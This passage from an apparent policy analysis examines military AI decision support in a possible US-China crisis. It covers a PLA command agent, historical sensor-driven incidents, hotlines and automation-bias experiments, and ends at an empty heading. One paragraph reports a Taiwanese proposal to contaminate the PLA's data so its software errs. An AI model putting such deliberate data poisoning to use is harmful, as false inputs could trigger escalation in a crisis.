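It is also unclear how close the agent is to use in the field. The first news report seems to have been the South China Morning Post's *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, from April 2026. Its opening lines say the PLA is "reportedly" deploying the agent. CW Pakistan reports that the researchers have built it into a command platform that can support battalion operations, while The Defense Post, which relies on the South China Morning Post, describes a system in testing. Connecting the agent to a command platform goes beyond a laboratory demonstration, but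 no public evidence shows a combat unit using it.

News stories of this kind warrant caution because an earlier one was disputed. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post, citing a paper in the same journal, reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, which makes one of the models, fell 11.5 per cent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the paper showed no link between Baidu and the PLA.

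The university's other work suggests the agent is a serious project that still has some way to go. Four of its researchers were already working on one of the agent's main tasks in 2022, when Deng, Jiang and colleagues published a method for listing the critical information a commander needs. In September 2026 the university's big data and decision-making laboratory invited outside researchers to apply for funding, in its *2026 Open Fund Guide*. Eight of the 12 topics are about handling data, including how to label it, how to stop errors from building up in automatic labelling, and how to judge whether merged data can be trusted. Another topic is how several AI agents can draft plans together and reach trustworthy decisions. The offer to fund outside work on these problems suggests the laboratory has not yet solved them.

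### What Chinese experts doubt

Chinese specialists have written quite openly about what could go wrong with military AI. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, analysed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of them, and most of the rest came from defence companies and civilian universities. Bresnick picked the 59 out of 130 because they discussed obstacles, so they show what the doubters worry about but not how common doubt is among Chinese experts.

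Data is one of the biggest worries. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and several authors fear that it lacks the combat data to train its systems. Exercises are less intense than combat, so systems trained on exercise data may behave differently in a war. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complain that the military still keeps some records on paper. Even real combat data might be hard to label with confidence, because battle is confusing and the enemy would be trying to deceive.

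The PLA hopes that simulation can partly make up for its lack of combat experience. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens 2025) describes using simulations both to train troops who have never fought and to produce data for an eventual "command brain", a system for AI-enabled battlefield command that PLA researchers regard as a distant goal. But people who have never fought a modern war would write the simulations, and software trained on the data would learn their assumptions. NDU Press (2025) describes another idea, training language models on ancient wars so that commanders can ask about similar cases, though those wars offer little guidance on a missile attack on Guam.

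The Chinese writers Bresnick studied also doubt that officers will trust recommendations the software can't explain. Some fear instead that people will trust it too much, and cite automation bias and inadvertent escalation. Others warn that unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely. The writers also say sensors have difficulty telling military ships from civilian ones in crowded waters, a problem Maven has in the Pacific.

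Some of these complaints, such as the claim that AI cannot handle abstract concepts or reason for itself, are now dated. Nearly all of them were written before ChatGPT appeared. The shortage of combat data remains, because better language models do not add records of real naval battles.

More recent PLA writers covered by Wang and colleagues also fear "information cocoons", in which officers stop looking for explanations the software hasn't offered. They expect AI to make mistakes so unlike human ones that officers overlook them, and they expect adversaries to feed it fake signals, maps and videos.

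The last fear is well founded. In a Taiwanese navy journal, Chang Chih-wei argues that the PLA's AI wargaming systems will shorten its decision loop and leave Taiwan's navy slower to respond. Chang proposes, among other measures, contaminating the PLA's data and causing its software to make mistakes. That might give Taiwan more time in a war, but it could be dangerous in a crisis, because software fed false data might report attack preparations that were not happening.

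The two studies of Chinese journals differ on escalation. Most of the Chinese experts Bresnick studied thought that new military technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes or make escalation harder to control. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation in their later sample and call it a possible blind spot. The samples are enough to explain the difference. Bresnick included work on strategic stability and work by civilian academics, while much of Wang and colleagues' RAND sample is engineering research from journals with PLA ties, where there is little reason to discuss escalation. Chinese experts may also have lost interest in the subject.

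### How PLA media read the Iran war

The Iran war was the PLA's best chance so far to observe AI-supported targeting on a large scale. On 23 April 2026 the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, published a commentary on the war, which Liu (2026) summarized for the South China Morning Post. The commentary called the war a "turning point" and the first in which AI was used throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to planning strikes and assessing the results. Maven does roughly the same, though Liu's summary doesn't name it.

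The newspaper urged the PLA to adopt AI faster. It wanted software that warns of threats, predicts what an enemy intends, and generates several battle plans and compares them numerically. The same article praised the prospect of responding to sudden threats within seconds and insisted on keeping a "human in the loop". It also called for "anti-AI" methods to disrupt an opponent's kill chains, which fits system-destruction warfare and would make Maven a target.

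Liu's summary doesn't mention the strike on the school in Minab, although China's state news agency covered it in some detail. The number of targets the Americans hit was the obvious lesson of the war for a military that wants to speed up, but it could also have learned that hurrying the people who check targets is dangerous.

### Tighter control from Beijing or more deference to machines

The documents support two opposite predictions about how AI will affect the speed of Chinese decisions. AI could slow them down by helping Beijing make more of them itself, or speed them up by leading inexperienced officers to do whatever the software recommends.

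The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" to describe officers' weaknesses. It says some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision support partly to make up for these weaknesses. Nouwens suggests that if corruption persists at the top, leaders may also see AI-enabled command as protection against disloyal officers.

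AI could centralize decisions, because software that gives a captain a clear picture can give Beijing the same one. Leaders could then make decisions they once had to leave to the officer on the scene. The PLA has asked for tools that would serve several levels of command, and in past incidents Beijing has taken hours to settle on a response. Officers might also defer to tools like the university's agent, which identifies what matters for a battalion commander. CW Pakistan describes a reluctance among Chinese officers to take responsibility for decisions, and following the software would be an easy way to avoid that responsibility.

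Official language doesn't clearly support either prediction. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published since 2018. The number that explicitly left the final decision or responsibility with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so their share of AI coverage grew only from about 5 to 6 per cent. Articles about command used operational language more than 20 times as often as the language of party control. Lim cautions that the newspaper prints what the institution has authorized, and that keyword counts can't show what officers believe or how they would behave.

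The PLA has experimented with giving an AI command, but only in a laboratory. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that researchers at the National Defence University had built a "virtual commander" with a human commander's experience, personality and flaws, and had given it supreme command in large computer war games. Keeping it in the laboratory fits the official line that a person must command real forces.

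But that line could encourage deference as easily as prevent it. An officer who will have to answer for a decision can protect himself by asking his superiors or by following the software's recommendation. His choice probably depends on how much time he has. If headquarters needs 40 minutes to reply, he can wait when the decision window is three hours but not when it is five minutes. In the shorter window, if he overrides the software and is wrong, he will have to justify overriding it. Both predictions could therefore come true, with Beijing making the decisions that can wait and the software in effect making the urgent ones. Anything that shortens the window would shift decisions from Beijing to the software.

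Early in a quarantine or an unannounced exercise, Beijing would have time to make many of the important decisions itself. The university tested its agent in an amphibious landing scenario, by which point leaders would already have chosen war. Beijing therefore seems more likely to keep control before the first shot, and commanders seem more likely to defer to software afterwards. The dangerous exception is a close encounter at sea or in the air, where there may be only seconds to decide, even in peacetime. This is an inference, because no published exercise shows how long Chinese commanders wait for instructions or how often they overrule their software.

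Centralizing decisions in Beijing wouldn't necessarily keep AI from influencing them, either, because the people there would be reading summaries prepared by software. Lim also doubts that the reports behind those summaries would be honest. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. The Central Military Commission knows about the problem, since it issued rules against "fabricated training results" at the end of 2025. But Lim found no *PLA Daily* article that linked the pressure to misreport with the quality of the data used for military AI.

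Lim's argument applies mainly to software that relies on human reports. If a brigade lies about its training, a program that tracks ships by radar will work the same, but a program that estimates whether the PLA could take Taiwan would base its estimate on false information. If Xi believed that estimate, he could start a war even after deciding slowly and carefully.

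## Past incidents: machine warnings, short deadlines and slow communication

Armed forces acted on machine warnings long before Maven existed. The older systems were primitive by comparison, but their users faced the same problem an officer in the Taiwan Strait would face. A screen showed them where something was, and they had a few minutes to work out what it was going to do.

### The Vincennes and an airliner, 1988

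On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran at 10:17 for a half-hour flight to Dubai. Seven minutes later the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser had chased Iranian gunboats into Iranian waters, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles to them.

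Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One operator had left the identification equipment trained on the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The display gave altitude as a number but didn't show whether it was rising or falling, so a sailor had to remember the last number and compare it with the new one during a gun battle.

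Psychologists call this scenario fulfilment, in which people who expect an attack interpret what they see as one. The crew had reason to expect an attack because, the year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship in the Gulf, USS Stark, with two missiles. The Stark's crew had not fired back, and 37 of them died.

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about ten, which at 400 knots gave him another 90 seconds. The delay didn't help because nobody gave him the correct altitude in that time. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had looked at his own radar and decided the aircraft was no danger, but he assumed that the crew of the more advanced ship knew something he didn't.

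The first public account was also wrong. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found it was at 10,000 feet and climbing, flew at 400 to 475 miles an hour, and never left the corridor. The covering letters to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) date Fogarty's report to 28 July and its final approval to 19 August, 47 days after the attack. The ship's computers had recorded the correct data all along. In a clash with China, the Chinese government would have chosen its response long before such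 a correction arrived.

When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that they cleared Aegis and blamed overwrought sailors who had misread it. That puts too little blame on the designers, because data is of limited use to sailors under fire if they can't tell from the screen whether an aircraft is climbing. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci disciplined nobody but announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for the operators, according to Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, uses the Vincennes as one of four cases in which flaws in the way the military buys and develops software contributed to the disaster.

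### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In the invasion of Iraq, American crews made the opposite mistake and trusted incorrect classifications by Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's identification signal wasn't getting through, and the battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both British airmen.

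The Army then brought in safety measures that were meant to put people firmly in control, but on 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A false missile track had appeared on the screen, and the crew brought their launchers to readiness as a precaution, expecting to decide later whether to fire. But the system was still set to fire automatically, so it fired.

Altogether, two of 11 Patriot launches hit allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. One reason is that real targets were rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board, which counted 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days. A system that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would still have produced about four false targets, nearly half the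 number of real ones. Brookings thinks automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss of the Tornado, although other systems might have prevented it if they had worked.

A Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, also failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile in February 1991, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and a rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. As *Machine Failing* explains, specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Software bought for a Taiwan crisis might likewise have to run for weeks in conditions its developers never tested.

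CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with Aegis to show how an organization's policies affect how its people use automation. The Army tended to run Patriot in automatic mode while the crew supervised. Navy captains set rules in advance for what Aegis could engage by itself and left other engagement decisions to people. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who spent 35 years working on Patriot, argues that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one in practice.

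The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safe. The Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and its crew was firmly in control. Aegis ships also had nowhere near 41,000 friendly sorties overhead while an enemy was firing missiles at them. Hawley's point about training does apply to Maven, since so many of its users are new to the system.

### Minutes of doubt, 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would need most of that time to decide and send orders.

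Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radars, which could have confirmed the attack once the missiles rose above the horizon, detected nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. Petrov later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. Much of the story depends on what he remembered years afterwards. His superiors would also have had a say before anyone launched. Even so, he had an idea of what a sensible attacker would do and access to radar that could not mistake sunlight for a missile, both of which the satellite system lacked.

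On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar raised the alarm over a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to the radar crew like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's defences before a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear strike. Within several minutes, officers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

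Specialists disagree about how dangerous that morning was, and some think the Russian system worked as it should. The more useful lesson may be that a warning sent to the right government can still fail to reach the people who need it. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the radar crew never got the message.

In both cases, waiting a few minutes brought better information. On the Vincennes, waiting another 90 seconds brought none, and on the Stark, hesitation was fatal. Faster processing would have helped Petrov if it had brought him the radar result sooner, but it would have made things worse if it had only sent the same satellite warning to Moscow more quickly.

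### The EP-3 collision, 2001

The best-known accident between US and Chinese forces was a mid-air collision unrelated to any sensor error. On the morning of 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 km from Hainan, an island in southern China. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its crew regained control and made an emergency landing on Hainan, less than half an hour after the collision.

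Both armed forces knew almost at once that their aircraft had collided, but a senior Chinese diplomat did not meet the US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, until about 12 hours later. Prueher was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and knew Chinese officers personally, yet he spent most of the day trying to reach somebody. This fits the pattern of early silence that Drew Holliday describes. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

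Better software could have reconstructed the flight paths within minutes, which might have shortened the argument over which aircraft had hit the other, but it could not have made officials in Beijing answer the phone. Drafting military options faster would not have shortened the 12-hour wait for Prueher's first meeting either.

Slow contact did not lead to fighting in 2001. The plane was on the ground, no attack was imminent, and either government could wait a day without losing anything. The same 12 hours of silence would be far more dangerous if the two sides' ships were still manoeuvring around each other, or if one of them had fired.

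### Close encounters since 2025

On 11 August 2025, a Chinese coast guard ship chasing a Philippine patrol vessel near Scarborough Shoal collided with a Chinese navy destroyer and crushed its own bow. The Philippine crew radioed an offer of medical help and reported no answer. A ship moving at 20 knots covers 100 metres in about ten seconds, so after a slightly different turn the destroyer could have hit the Philippine vessel, which the US-Philippine defence treaty covers.

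On 6 December 2025, Chinese fighters from the aircraft carrier Liaoning directed their radars at Japanese F-15s south-east of Okinawa, once for about three minutes in the afternoon and again, on and off, for about half an hour that evening. The Japanese aircraft detected the radar straight away. But pilots use radar both to search for other aircraft and to aim missiles, so the Japanese pilots couldn't tell whether the Chinese pilots meant to fire, and risked misreading their intent. Tokyo called the behaviour dangerous, and Beijing replied that its pilots were training normally and that the Japanese had come too close.

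In January 2026 a Chinese surveillance drone spent about eight minutes in the airspace of Pratas, a Taiwanese-held island in the northern South China Sea. It flew too high for the garrison's weapons and left after the Taiwanese broadcast warnings. Had it been within range, someone would have had about eight minutes to decide whether to shoot down an unarmed Chinese aircraft. That is hardly enough time for a useful conversation with Taipei and far too little for one with Beijing.

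Decision support could make some of these encounters safer. A program that predicts ships' courses might have warned the Chinese captains off Scarborough that they were about to collide. It would help less in judging whether a pilot who is deliberately frightening another pilot will attack, because he is trying to look as though he might.

### Which channels would work within hours

Washington and Beijing now have several ways to talk about a crisis, some of them new. The narrow test here is whether a message sent after a collision would, by the end of the day, reach someone who can stop the next move.

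| Channel or statement | Within hours? |
|---|---|
| Radio between ships or aircraft | Yes, within seconds, if the other crew answers |
| Defence hotline | Only if the other side agrees to take the call |
| Military working groups | No, because they meet on a schedule |
| Planned memorandum on crisis communication | Unknown, with no signing reported |
| AI incident channel | Unknown, with no published procedure |
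| Leaders' statements on human control | No, because they provide no way to make contact |

The defence hotline dates from 2008, and the difficulty has been getting China to take calls, not the equipment. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that US hotline calls to China had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China suspended several military dialogues to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. After American fighters shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. The ministers did not hold talks until April 2024.

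China's silence on crisis hotlines is partly deliberate. Chinese officials have compared the hotlines to a seat belt for a speeding driver, because they think the United States would send more ships and aircraft close to China if it felt safer doing so. The people who answer may also lack permission to say anything until the leadership has met. Adding more hotlines would not remove either reason for the silence.

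In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was useful, but it doesn't cover a captain's decision to fire a conventional missile. It also didn't keep the two militaries talking. Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that within days China's defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart, the first such breakdown in a year.

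Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 led to more agreements on communication. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact could make stability last longer than personal diplomacy between the leaders would. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which carries the interview, notes that the Chinese statement gave few details.

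Nobody has published what counts as an AI incident, who would answer the call, or how quickly. Even if these were settled, the channel would be hard to use after a clash at sea, because the caller would first have to know that AI was involved. Weeks after the strike on the school in Minab, investigators were still trying to establish whether it was. A government that waited to find out would miss the hours that matter, but calling immediately would risk blaming software for something a person did on purpose.

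The memorandum could matter more because it concerns military crises whatever their cause. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profil, summarizing a South China Morning Post story, reported that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks and that the two sides were trying to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. There seems to be no public report that they finished. A memorandum would pass the test if it committed each side to answering within, say, an hour and named an officer authorized to do so.

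The existing military talks are regular but slow. A working group on crisis communications, led by a Pentagon official responsible for China and a PLA senior colonel, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) describes the group's meetings as annual, and Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) describes this one as the fourth. Later that month, naval officers meeting in Shanghai reviewed how well both sides were following their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Such meetings can prevent accidents by teaching crews what to expect from each other. They would also help after an accident if the officers who had met could phone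 each other directly, but Prueher knew many Chinese officers in 2001 and those contacts did not help him for 12 hours.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new principle to CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. He said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This is broader than the Lima statement, which is limited to nuclear weapons. But human involvement did not prevent the Vincennes and Patriot incidents, and human commanders approved the target in Minab. The principle also covers only "major" operations, which leaves out the encounters most likely to start a crisis by accident, such as two ships turning towards each other off a reef.

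These arrangements are better than what Prueher had if a crisis lasts a week. But the only channel that clearly works in the first few hours is bridge-to-bridge radio, which connects two captains who may both be waiting for orders.

### What a handful of cases can prove

The famous cases are a poor sample because people remember disasters and narrow escapes. It helps to sort them by whether the machine was right and how people responded.

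| | People went along with the machine | People doubted or misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | Routine work that nobody writes up | Vincennes, 1988 |
| Machine wrong | Patriot, 2003 | Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 |

The top left box probably has by far the most cases, but hardly any of them are in the historical record. Even most of the failures are forgotten. In the 18 months to June 1980, American officers had to evaluate 147 possible missile threats, all of them false, and only a few of those episodes became well known. Without a count of the cases in each box, nobody can say whether people trust machines too much or too little on average, or whether a faster system would make mistakes more common.

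The cases prove that trained crews can misread accurate data, and that they can fire on a false track even after new safety rules. One example is enough to refute the claim that having a person in the loop prevents such errors. The evidence on political contact is more consistent. China went silent after the collision in 2001 and the balloon incident in 2023, and Holliday found the same pattern in other incidents. But these were all peacetime crises in which Beijing could safely wait, and nobody knows whether Xi would stay silent for 12 hours if missiles had already been launched.

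To find out how often people follow bad advice or reject good advice, researchers need to control how often the machine is wrong, which they can do in an experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one such experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy.

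## Experiments: whether people rely on the machine too much

The West Point cadets did a task that polling companies had given three years earlier, in 2022, to about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. In the task, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), participants saw a picture of a military aircraft and had to say whether it was friendly or an enemy's, based on the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail.

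All participants began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether their answer was right. They then completed ten rounds with a time limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. In the first five of these, they could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. The last five were harder because one of the three features could be missing altogether.

After giving a first answer, participants usually got a recommendation and could keep their answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied three things: whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. This made eight conditions with advice. In a ninth, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

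People with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time when the advice came from an AI. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a little more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures reliance but can't by itself show that people relied too much. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so some of this reliance was sensible. The falling part of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to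 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

There is some evidence that people with more AI background also relied on AI more wisely. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose with AI background from about half to nearly 70 per cent.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets in May 2025. They had invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 study who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

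| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, raw rate | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, raw rate | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted rate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing, but 6.5 per cent for an AI and 6.1 per cent for a human. Neither difference was significant among the civilians. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates of changing about twice as high as its text does, for both groups, without explaining why.)

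Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. Testing is a better reason to trust an adviser than being human is, but in this experiment the label gave no indication of accuracy, because the researchers had decided at random whether each piece of advice was right. The cadets had no way of knowing that. An officer in a crisis might also not know that a contractor's assurance was a poor guide if the tests took place in very different conditions, such as a desert.

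### What the percentages count

The raw and adjusted rates for wrong advice differ mostly because they have different denominators. Cadets got AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds and switched to a wrong answer in 20 of them (3.9 per cent). But the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. Dividing by that half, about 258 rounds, raises the cadets' rate to 7.8 per cent, and the same correction raises the public's rate from 9.0 to 18 per cent.

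The adjusted rates are based only on the 870 rounds, across both groups, in which the AI gave wrong advice. They also adjust for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI, though this adjustment evidently changes little. So when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12, and civilians between one time in six and one in five.

The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, should have received AI advice about 524 times. The count of 516 is so close to this that it almost certainly includes rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

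If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, right advice would have contradicted them only about 59 times, but the paper counts 229 rejections. Most of these would then be cadets who kept an answer that was already right, which is hardly algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure trust and reliance, similarly points out that a measure of reliance may not show whether people were right before they got the advice. The near-identical figures of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent therefore don't establish that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms, or that either group is very averse.

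The result on wrong advice holds despite this problem and may even be stronger than it looks. Wrong advice contradicts only people whose first answer was right. The cadets were probably right more often, so wrong advice misled them less despite having more chances to do so.

Why it misled them less is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI as the reason, but say they can't prove it. In their model, neither AI background nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice, although a straight-line term for AI background could miss a curve like the one in the earlier study. The civilians also answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI mistakes a common experience. Recognising aircraft hasn't changed since then, as the researchers argue, but people's readiness to believe an AI may have.

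### What officers say they trust

Cadets would not be the ones advising an admiral, but Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed higher-ranking officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI technologies for use in a large war against an equally strong opponent. Lushenko, who teaches at the Army War College, randomly varied nine features of the technologies, such as precision, autonomy and the number of civilian deaths, and rescaled the officers' trust ratings to run from 0 to 1.

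Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when people and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 at the worst civilian toll. International regulation raised trust, but whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no significant difference. This slightly eases the concern that officers would trust AI merely because the other side was using it.

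The sample was small (nearly 100 officers), according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Lushenko also surveyed nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes, who were more willing than the senior officers to work with inaccurate AI, especially if it helped the mission. This is compatible with the West Point result, since training may make cadets warier than civilians their age but still less wary than senior officers.

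These surveys measure opinions, which may be a poor guide to what officers would do. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve systems they distrust, and called this a serious problem. The 2026 study is about "strategic-level" decisions, but the officers were rating a technology in a war that had already begun. Nobody asked them whether to believe a program's estimate that China was about to attack. Lushenko also notes that a survey can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

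### Soldiers asked to approve a strike

The largest military experiment found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants got more detail about the information behind a recommendation. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky criticizes scholars for repeating the fear that people will rubber-stamp AI recommendations so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He also warns against relying too heavily on one study.

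The warning is apt, because the experiment compared trust in software with trust in people. Suppose 60 per cent of proposed strikes deserve approval, whether people or software propose them. If soldiers approve 80 per cent of the strikes people propose and 70 per cent of those software proposes, they are more sceptical of the software but still approve too many of its strikes. To detect overreliance, researchers have to know which recommendations were wrong, as they did in the aircraft task.

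Reports from the war in Gaza also seem to suggest that people rely on the machine too much. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the paper's reference to reports that operators approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds, and wonders whether soldiers behave differently when researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues, however, think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept.

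An Australian experiment found almost no reliance on AI labels, whether they were right or wrong. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 81 officer cadets watched clips of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to shoot a person who was approaching or passing friendly troops. Some clips carried labels like those an AI would draw around objects, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference. In one series of clips, the cadets made far more mistakes when the person held a camera than a rifle, so they often shot somebody harmless, and correct labels did not significantly help.

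The cadets knew that the labels could be wrong and could see the person for themselves, which may be why they ignored the software. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Even so, the result counts against expecting soldiers to obey whatever appears on the screen, or expecting better software to save civilians.

### Time pressure and who answers first

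None of these military studies isolates the effect of time pressure, which matters most in a crisis. In the nine-country study, people with AI advice changed their answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both a tighter time limit and a missing feature, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a medical experiment in which 28 participants read tissue samples with AI advice, found that time pressure led to a modest but statistically significant increase in reliance on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, participants gave it an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

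Time pressure can also make people rely less on the machine. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people made a decision before seeing the AI's advice. They were more likely to accept the advice when they had more time. In another experiment, people saw the advice at the start, and those under time pressure tended to stay with it. The likely explanation is that people in a hurry anchor on the answer they already have.

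In the West Point experiment, the cadets committed to an answer before the AI gave its advice, so anchoring would have helped them resist that advice. In Maven, the analyst sees the yellow box and its label before forming an opinion. Anchoring would then favour the software, and more strongly the less time the analyst had. The cadets rarely followed wrong advice, but a targeting cell may follow it more often, even if staffed by the same cadets.

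### From silhouettes to a crisis

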